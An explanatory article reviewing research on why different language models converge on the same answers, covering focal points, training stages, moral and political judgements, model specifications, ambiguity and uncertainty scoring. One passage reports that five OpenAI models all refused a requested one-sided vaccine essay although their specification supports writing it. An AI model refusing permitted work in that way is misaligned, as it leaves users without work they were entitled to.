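The agreement might depend on how a model interprets its task. A person asked to name any city may choose differently if they can win a prize for naming the same city as a stranger. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of matching problem famous in 1960, when he showed that people who can't communicate often coordinate anyway by choosing something each expects the other to notice. For example, most people who need to match a stranger's choice of heads or tails choose heads. Such an answer is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

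In experiments published in 1994, the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden distinguished three ways salience can lead people to the same answer. An answer has primary salience if it tends to come to mind when someone is picking without trying to match anyone. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to come to other people's minds. It has Schelling salience if it stands out as the one to coordinate on, whether or not it is anybody's first thought. For example, someone asked for a positive number might think of 7, but choose 1 to match a stranger because it comes first.

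*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 1994 experiments to compare 301 Americans with 16 language models. The twelve requests included ones for a city, a colour, a disease and a letter of the alphabet. In the picking condition, any valid answer would do. In the matching condition, the instructions offered a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and in the differing condition they offered one for giving a different answer. Each person took part in only one condition and could win a real dollar, while the models' reward existed only in the instructions. Each model answered every request 50 times in each condition.

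| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing pays | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

The figures are agreement rates averaged over the twelve requests. The picking row supports the census using different requests and people who did nearly the same task as the models. Two different models were more than twice as likely to agree as two people, even though neither had any reason to agree.

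In the matching condition, models changed their answers in ways that suggest they were looking for focal points. The number 1 made up 6% of the numbers chosen in the picking condition and 79% in the matching condition. E, the most common letter in English text, went from the fifth most common choice of letter to half of all letters chosen. Primary salience can't explain these changes, because the most common answers in the picking condition were no longer the most common when models tried to match.

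The matching and differing prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly before answering, but the picking prompt did not. Some of the rise in agreement from 58% with the picking prompt to 72% with the matching prompt might therefore come from extra thought. In the census, 22 of 25 models that can answer with or without a reasoning step gave more conventional answers with it. Because the matching and differing prompts both included the instruction, their results can be compared directly, and the reward alone lowered the agreement rate between copies of a model from 72% to 27%.

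Differing ought to be the easier task. Someone who picks at random from n possible answers matches a partner only 1/n of the time, whatever the partner does. That is about 8% of the time for the twelve months and almost never for cities. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but two copies that reason the same way can arrive at the same obscure city. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, about as often as when they were only asked to pick an answer. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 got down to 11%, still about three times the human rate. Models did better when told to write a long list of valid answers and choose one at random.

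Models are sometimes worse than people at finding focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models agreed more than people when they were simply asked to pick an answer. When the aim was to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied on shared culture and the models tended to choose whatever was central among the options. When told to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models did as well as people or better. More reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which was useless for coordination because the researchers had shuffled the lists.

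Agreement between two different models rose from 37% to 53% when the prompt mentioned a partner and a reward for matching. This matters to an overseer because the prompt added no new information about cities or numbers.

### Where the shared answers come from

Models that name the same tree may do so because they have read about the same trees. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models also agree when they have no shared knowledge to draw on. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to choose A, B, C or D after each one. They report correlations between models as high as 0.35.

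If the figure is a Cohen's kappa, the measure that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use to chart the pairs, a shared preference for one letter would not be enough to produce it. Kappa subtracts the agreement that two respondents would reach by chance, given how often each uses each letter. If two models both answered "C" nine times out of ten regardless of the string, their kappa would be about zero. A kappa of 0.35 between models that use all four letters equally often would mean that they match on about 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance. Such models must be reacting to the strings in similar ways. Perhaps a capital B in the string makes both more likely to answer "B", but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. The researchers attribute the correlation to inductive biases, tendencies that models get from their design and training and that go beyond the facts they have learned.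 The correlation appeared with random sampling on or off.

For ordinary words, how common a word is in the texts models learned from affects which words are candidates, but it doesn't explain why one of them wins so heavily. Parikh tested this with a database of word frequencies. If a program chose among the models' own answers in proportion to how common each word is, the winning answer would get an average share of about 12%. The observed share was 63%. The winner was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Within a category, though, more common words did tend to get more answers.

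Training offers a better explanation. A developer first trains a base model to continue text, then puts it through several stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training makes it more likely to give the kind of reply that raters prefer, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards successful answers. Most companies release only the finished model, but a few open projects publish a copy after each stage. Parikh ran the census on three such series of copies, with twenty answers per request, and measured how often each copy gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

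| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three, supervised fine-tuning is the largest step towards the shared answer. The size of the step is a little misleading, because some of what the model learns at this stage is how to answer. A base model may continue "Name a tree" with another request instead of naming a tree.

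Parikh separated the two by looking at the probabilities the models assigned to answers. For each category, he took the other models' top answers, about six of them, and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. Base models ranked the shared favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. The preference for "oak" therefore seems to come largely from the original training text, and fine-tuning makes the model follow it more reliably. According to Parikh, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also argues that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies agreement already present in the base model.

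"Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never picked it in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those include a simulated tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". Those examples are a plausible source of the preference, though Parikh points out that the evidence is only a correlation. Training a copy of the model without them would test whether they are the cause.

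Other researchers blame preference training. According to Parikh's summary of this work, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, makes a model's output less varied, and *The Alignment Tax* (2026) traces the loss of variety within single models to this stage. These findings are compatible with the census, because a model that repeats itself may not agree with other models. If one model always said "oak" and another always said "elm", neither model's answers would vary, but their agreement rate would be zero.

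Qiu and colleagues report results that are harder to explain by supervised fine-tuning alone. They compared longer responses from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence matching and overlap in wording also showed the models becoming more similar, so the change is not just an artifact of the embeddings. Preference training can therefore increase agreement between models. The two studies may differ because later training has less to change in a one-word answer than in a long response, which involves many choices of content. The Allen Institute for AI developed both series, so similar preference data might also have made them more alike.

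Post-training can also reduce agreement. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same base model, but trained v3.2 further. v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. Surprisal was 1.61 bits for v3-0324 and 3.23 bits for v3.2, the third highest in the census. Much of the difference comes from how widely v3.2 samples. When Parikh requested the least random setting, the surprisal gap narrowed from 1.6 bits to about 0.5.

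Whether newer models agree more than older ones depends on the family. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have moved towards the shared answers, while several of the latest Claude models have moved away from them. When Parikh compared models only with others of similar size, there was no clear trend across the six main families.

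## What lies behind agreement on questions of value?

People ask models whether a friend behaved badly or whether a politician deserves admiration. If several models give the same answer, that answer may come from common human opinion, the language of the question, a developer's training, or a written rule about what the model should say.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 500 short moral cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. Each case had two possible verdicts, such as "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". Three annotators from a pool of five, all with a broadly Central European background, judged each case, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

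Two of these models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, and two annotators did so 88.1% of the time. The researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but works for groups of more than two:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The models' kappa was 0.815 and the annotators' was 0.755. The models' kappa corresponds to a chance level of about 52%.

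Each of the three models matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of cases. If the models had departed from the majority independently, two of them would have agreed on about 80% of cases (0.886² + 0.114²). They agreed on 91%, so they tend to depart from the majority on the same cases. When one model goes against the majority, a second does too roughly six times in ten. In one case, a seller thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but all three models found it unreasonable. Some of the shared departures may only reflect narrow majorities. The annotators' agreement rate implies that they split two to one on about 18% of cases, and a larger group might have decided some of those differently.

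For three of the five types of case, annotators and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Where they could choose several, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of reasons both respondents chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and disrespect and the other picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two of the leading models | A person and a model |
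|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse (agreement rate) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair (agreement rate) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The last column also includes four smaller open models. People's principles overlap with each other's only slightly more than with the models', so much of the gap between people and models probably comes from ordinary variation in people's reasons. The similarity among the models' reasons is more striking.

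People and models differ most clearly in their reasons for rejecting excuses. In one case, a driver says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Still, matching verdicts are poor evidence that a model would judge a new case as people do, because someone who objects to the theft and someone who objects to the unpaid toll would disagree if the driver owned the car.

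A model that matches the human majority could also have reached its verdict in several ways. It could have absorbed a common opinion from its training text, learned which answers raters reward, or followed a developer's rule. When nearly everyone thinks an action is wrong, all of these lead to the same answer, and so would finding the moral truth, if there is one.

### When people are split

Cases that divide people are more informative, because there is no common opinion for a model to repeat. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas had an average of 32 human judgements each. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum, so that the tested models would be less likely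 to recall the original replies. They then asked ten models, released in 2024 or early 2025, for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given.

They compared the two groups by measuring the difference between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that did. The difference was small on dilemmas where people largely agreed and grew as human agreement fell, reaching 0.34 for OpenAI's models on the dilemmas that divided people most. Even the best models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

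A panel of different models is a fairer comparison with a crowd than one model asked the same question 32 times, since one person asked 32 times would also repeat themselves. When Russo and colleagues drew the answers from all ten models, the gap on the most divided dilemmas was still 0.31. If people split evenly on a dilemma, a gap of 0.31 means that the panel gave one verdict 81% of the time. Two answers drawn from the panel would then match about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²), compared with 50% for two people. An overseer who saw only the panel's answers would think the dilemma much easier than people find it.

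The models' explanations were narrower too. The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models mostly appealed to familiar human values and left out the less common ones. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

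The models could give more varied verdicts. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values from those that people had mentioned for each topic, and told the model to judge the dilemma using a different set each time. On the most divided dilemmas, this reduced the gap from 31 percentage points to 5. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method uses information from the human answers it is meant to reproduce. But the new instructions added no facts about the dilemma, so much of the panel's agreement came from the weights that models give to different values when nobody specifies any.

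Broader questions also divide people, such as whether morality has a divine source or whether individuals should put their group first. Researchers had previously given models surveys designed for people, including *The Economist*, which used the World Values Survey. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six developers a new survey of 42 broad questions with 119 possible positions. Each model took the survey ten times. For about half of the positions, either every model endorsed the position every time or no model ever did.

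That is a demanding standard, since one different answer out of eighty is enough to fail it. Shared rejections also count as agreement, so the figure doesn't mean the models endorsed half of the positions. They agreed that the social and political order is unjust, that people are equal and depend on one another, and that humanity should live in harmony with nature. They disagreed most about whether morality has a source beyond the human world, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether the group comes before the individual. Nobody has collected human answers to this version of the survey, so the results can't show whether people would agree less.

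### Language and country

Of the eight models, only the two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, put the group before the individual. Two models are too few to establish a national pattern, but a larger study also suggests one.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Answers to direct political questions can change with small differences in wording, so the researchers instead asked each model to describe a public figure, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programmes. Then, in a new conversation, the same model rated how favourably the description presented that person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this for 3,991 figures, in up to six languages per model.

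The ratings depended on the language of the prompt and the developer's region. English, French and Spanish prompts produced similar results, relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. Russian prompts led to descriptions more critical of the West. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

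Models from the same country did not all agree, either. In English, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's. These models date from 2024, and later versions may differ. Even so, the choice of models and language can decide whether a panel is unanimous. For example, four American models might all describe a Hong Kong activist warmly in English, while none of four Chinese models might do so in Chinese.

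A model that gives different moral verdicts in different languages might be adopting the views of each language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 open models and dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged. If models adopted local views, they should match Hindi speakers when answering in Hindi about as well as they match English speakers when answering in English. But the F1 score, which reaches 1 when every verdict matches the human majority's, was 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

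Changing the language therefore changes the verdict but does not reliably move it closer to the local one. Models may be less competent in Hindi, which would lower the score even if they had no preference for English-speaking morality. However, the reasons they gave are harder to explain by poor Hindi or Arabic. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their results, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. Based on earlier work on Western moral judgement, the researchers expected this emphasis in English and Spanish, but not in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. The analysis covers only one model, so others may not share the pattern.

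Two models can thus agree on a dilemma in English and disagree on the same dilemma in Arabic. If a model named different capitals of Pennsylvania in two languages, at least one answer would be wrong. A change of verdict on a moral dilemma might instead reflect a difference between communities, but these results suggest that models often fail to reproduce that difference.

### The effect of post-training

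Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so consistent differences between the models suggest that something else in their training matters. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 short scenes to 21 models from six developers and asked them to rate how wrong the behaviour in each scene was, from 0 to 4. The scenes came from an earlier survey of a representative sample of Americans. They are based on moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes moral judgement as a response to several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

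On average, models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's formed the most distinct group. But the larger and newer models of almost every developer had moved away from the human average in the same direction. Models from different developers can therefore differ recognisably and still share a bias that makes them agree more often. Kirgis suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he cannot tell whether the differences arise before or during post-training.

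One way to tell is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it, since both learned from the same original text. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. More than 5,000 adults, mostly in the United States, had already answered it. The base model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive. The assistant scored clearly lower on all three, close to the eight models in the main study. The two did not differ significantly on enticing.

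The researchers suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in users' requests may lead it to describe the world as more dangerous. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the questionnaire covers general outlook, not moral positions. Base models are also hard to survey because they may answer at random, and random answers would average out near the middle of the scale, which could be mistaken for a moderate human outlook.

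Experiments that train a model and measure what changes give stronger evidence. *Value Drifts* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on a collection of chatbot conversations and measured its stances on topics such as abortion. The paper then applied preference training, using three methods and two popular datasets, and the stances remained largely as supervised fine-tuning had left them. This fits the results for one-word answers, where supervised fine-tuning was the largest step towards the shared choice. It also suggests that raters' preferences don't explain every shared value, although a developer who collected preferences about abortion specifically might well change a model's stance on it.

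Few studies of models' values alter the training in this way. Most compare finished products, which can differ at once in the text they were first trained on, fine-tuning examples, raters and rules. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025), models from eight companies reached broadly similar judgements on classic dilemmas such as the runaway trolley. The researchers think the models' shared caution probably comes from post-training, and the models' knowledge of moral philosophy from the original text. They call this an inference because nobody outside the companies can separate the stages experimentally. Buyl and colleagues faced the same limitation and did not try to identify the causes of the differences they found.

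### Written rules

A developer can also settle a question of value in a model specification, a document that describes how its models should behave. Developers use these documents in training. OpenAI's specification includes the principles "assume an objective point of view" and "no topic is off limits", as quoted in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025).

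Governments make rules about models' values too. A US executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy language models only if they met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values. The Chinese measures were in force when Buyl and colleagues ran their comparison. Those measures may explain part of the contrast between Chinese and American models, and the text the models were trained on may also contribute. Buyl and colleagues doubt that any rule can make a model neutral, because people's idea of neutrality depends on their culture and politics.

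Zhang and colleagues generated requests that set two values against each other to find where specifications don't give a model clear guidance. They drew pairs at random from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had Claude and OpenAI models write the requests. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with giving good business advice.

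Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered requests that set two accepted values against each other. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by how widely the scores spread. Out of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced one among most of the models. Those figures are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because the requests were meant to be difficult, but they show how easily models' agreement can break down when such values conflict.

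OpenAI trains its models to follow the same specification, which allows a closer look at the role of rules. Three models read the specification and judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. Five OpenAI models all complied on 76.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on only 17.9% of requests where they disagreed strongly. Part of this drop is expected, because five very different answers are more likely to include one that doesn't comply.

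That explanation doesn't work for requests on which all five models failed. If the rules clearly allowed some answer, more varied answers should have been more likely to include it. Yet all five failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and on only 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem often lies in the specification. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised fairness to poorer customers and another emphasised the market. The judges found that both had broken the rule about objectivity, but it is hard to see how a helpful answer could have avoided taking a view of fairness.

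The judges also had trouble applying the rules. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. Two judges given the same instruction to be factual disagreed about a science curriculum for a parent who wanted to leave out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

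If disagreement often points to gaps in the rules, agreement will sometimes point to a clear rule. An overseer who sees five OpenAI models give the same answer may have learned what their specification requires. But the models were trained on the same document, so their answers are largely not independent. A sixth model trained on it would add almost no evidence, and the models would agree just as strongly if OpenAI had written a worse rule. Models from other companies help only if those companies decided the question separately, and they may have written similar rules because they face similar laws and customers.

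Models can also agree when they break the rules in their specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the models were following principles about factual accuracy, but the specification also includes an instruction to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". In its similar example about a tobacco company, the model is supposed to write the requested business plan without raising moral concerns. Evidence can settle whether vaccines do more harm than good, but not whether a model should write a one-sided essay about them on request. The models all responded the same way even though the specification supports both writing the essay and refusing.

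## What happens when a question is ambiguous or the evidence does not settle it?

When a question is ambiguous, each model picks one interpretation and answers that, usually without mentioning the other interpretations. If the models pick the same one, their answers look like ordinary agreement about a fact, and readers may not notice that a choice was made, as with the vaccine essay.

Suppose a user asks "Who won the championship?" just after a tennis final and a chess match. Every model can correctly name both winners, but 90% interpret the question as being about tennis and the other 10% as being about chess. Two randomly chosen models then give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and about 99% of those shared answers are the tennis champion (0.81/0.82).

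Whether requiring agreement helps users depends on how many of them mean tennis. If half do, one model answers the intended question half the time, and two models that agree do no better. If only 30% do, one model answers the intended question 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), but when two models agree, their answer is to the intended question about 30% of the time. Requiring agreement lowers the rate because it throws out most of the answers about chess, which most users wanted.

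### Missing knowledge and several acceptable answers

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself when several answers are acceptable. A model that doesn't know who won a particular chess match has the epistemic kind. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of the aleatoric kind. Knowing more about sport would not tell a model which championship the user meant.

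Most tools for flagging unreliable answers don't distinguish ambiguous questions from questions the evidence doesn't settle. They give each answer a single uncertainty score, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words, how much its answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly, or how confident it says it is. When the score comes from repeated answers, low uncertainty just means that the model usually gave the same answer.

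*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen of these methods on five models, using 539 questions in three versions each. The first version had one right answer. The second accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a detail that the question needed, for example by replacing a region's name with "that region".

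Ambiguous questions got lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly. When a model doesn't have the answer, its guesses tend to vary, but on ambiguous questions the models often kept to one reading. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time. The prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, so the models might ask more often in ordinary use, but it did not require them to choose the same reading every time.

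Questions with several right answers raised the scores instead. If a model spreads its answers evenly over N acceptable ones, each has probability 1/N and scores −log₂(1/N), which rises with N. When asked to name a tree, a model that named a hundred trees equally often would score 6.6 bits, although every answer would be right. A model that says "oak" 95% of the time scores only 0.07 bits when it says "oak". The first model would look less knowledgeable, when the only difference is how varied their choices are.

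Goloburda and colleagues compared each model's answers with other answers from the same model. Separate models could interpret a question differently, and an overseer would then see from their disagreement that it was ambiguous. But the models probably share many default interpretations, since they learned from similar text. Nahum and colleagues mention the question "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which people usually ask about American money. A panel of models that unanimously answered "Alexander Hamilton" would be wrong for a Canadian looking at a note with Viola Desmond on it.

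### Looking for the other readings

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, look for hidden readings by having a model answer clarified versions of the question. They use a formula from earlier work that divides the uncertainty about an answer in two:

Total uncertainty = uncertainty removed by clarifying the question + average uncertainty that remains

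They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is 0 when only one answer is possible and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In the championship example, the models' answers split 90% to 10%, which gives 0.47 bits. If every model had chosen the tennis reading, the entropy would be 0. If we instead treat the two readings as equally plausible and ask about each separately, the models all name one person for tennis and another for chess, so the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it from the wording.

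The method then traces the ambiguity to particular phrases. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", the man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a building or the side of a river. Learning that he is a robber makes the river unlikely, so the value of clarifying one phrase depends on whether the other is already clear. Lee and colleagues average each phrase's contribution over every possible order of clarifying the phrases. Game theorists call this average the phrase's Shapley value.

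Nahum and colleagues object to using answers to measure ambiguity at all. If "the champion" in a question could mean the tennis or the chess champion, a model that knows only the tennis champion may give the same name for both, and the ambiguity is missed. A model may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Their method instead has a model list the possible readings of the question, merges duplicates, and measures the entropy of the readings without generating any answers.

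The best version of the method that counts a question's possible readings ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 63.3% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. Guessing would score 50%, so neither is good, but counting readings needed between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much generated text. It also flags some questions whose ambiguity doesn't change the answer. In "What is the tallest building in the world?", height could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but if both readings lead to the same building, models that agree on it may well be right whichever the user meant.

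Another approach, used in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), is to predict whether a question is ambiguous and interpret the uncertainty score accordingly. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two defensible answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the game stops getting harder. A system that relied on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, estimated a 73.8% chance of error. Adding the ambiguity prediction reduced that estimate to 0.0%. Ambiguity can therefore also appear as disagreement among a model's answers, when the model switches between readings of the question.

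On AmbigQA, a collection of questions typed into a search engine, the prediction made semantic entropy better at picking out wrong answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Its score rose from 0.421 to 0.513, where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting every wrong answer first. The classifier that makes the prediction is fairly weak. Given one ambiguous and one clear question from AmbigQA, it ranks them correctly 69% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Surprisingly, the human labels it was meant to predict raised the score less, to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded prediction is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have picked up on question difficulty, since the models did worse on the ambiguous questions.

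### When several ratings are defensible

Ambiguity also affects grading. Developers often use one model (a judge) to rate another model's output for properties such as toxicity or helpfulness. To check the judge, they collect several people's ratings of each item, combine them into a single "correct" rating, and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many items have no single correct rating. For example, a comment may be toxic in one culture and ordinary teasing in another. The paper calls such rating tasks indeterminate.

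A rater who thinks that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable usually can't say so, because the form allows only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice and compare it with a response set, where raters mark every option they find reasonable. What a forced choice records depends on the raters' views and on how they pick when they have no clear preference. Here are two invented groups rating whether a comment is toxic, where 90% of the undecided people in group A pick "no":

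| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "no" is reasonable | 20% | 92% |
| Both are reasonable | 80% | 0% |
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 0% | 8% |
| Choose "no" when forced | 92% | 92% |

In group A, the last figure is 20% plus 90% of 80%, or 92%. Two random raters from either group would agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²), and the developer would record "no" as the correct rating with equal confidence for both groups. But four in five raters in group A would have accepted "yes". They agree mostly because they share a habit of picking "no" when in doubt. A panel of models with the same habit would agree just as often.

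Forcing raters to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree. If people choose "no" when in doubt and a model acting as judge chooses "yes", their ratings will conflict even when both would accept either answer. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge the toxicity of online comments and found that the usual checks selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when the checks allowed for more than one acceptable rating.

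### Many profiles, one model

Philosophers have long argued about whether successful science describes the world as it is or only predicts what people will observe. Both sides accept the same experiments, so the evidence may well not settle the question. Earlier researchers had asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate 30 statements related to this debate, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, a short profile of each of these 535 people and told it to answer as that person would.

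The model's average ratings differed from people's by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, but its ratings were much less spread out. People's ratings tended to be spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value. Similar averages can hide this difference, because a group split evenly between 0 and 100 has the same average as a group in which everyone answers 50.

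The narrow spread shows how little one model's answers varied when the prompt described different people. Because all 535 profiles went to that same model, the spread is not evidence that separate models agree.

### Newcomb's problem

Researchers have also asked many models about Newcomb's problem, another unsettled question. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

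Evidential decision theory recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects matter. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes adds $1,000, so this theory recommends taking both. Playing the game would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree that people who take one box will leave richer on average.

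*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes these as two particularly influential schools and criticizes one writer for taking the causal side in a dispute without giving any formal reason. The argument continues in work such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about situations like this. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them. A capability question might ask what a theory recommends, while an attitude question asks what the model itself would recommend, such as whether a player should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that two respondents who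 picked at random would agree on these questions about 34% of the time, so only agreement well above that level needs an explanation.

The 2024 study found that models with better scores on the capability questions and on general tests were more likely to take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarises this result and a check from June 2025 in which every model took one box. The post repeats the exercise with models from early 2026 and reports that every major model took one box. "Thirder" in the title refers to a separate puzzle about probability.

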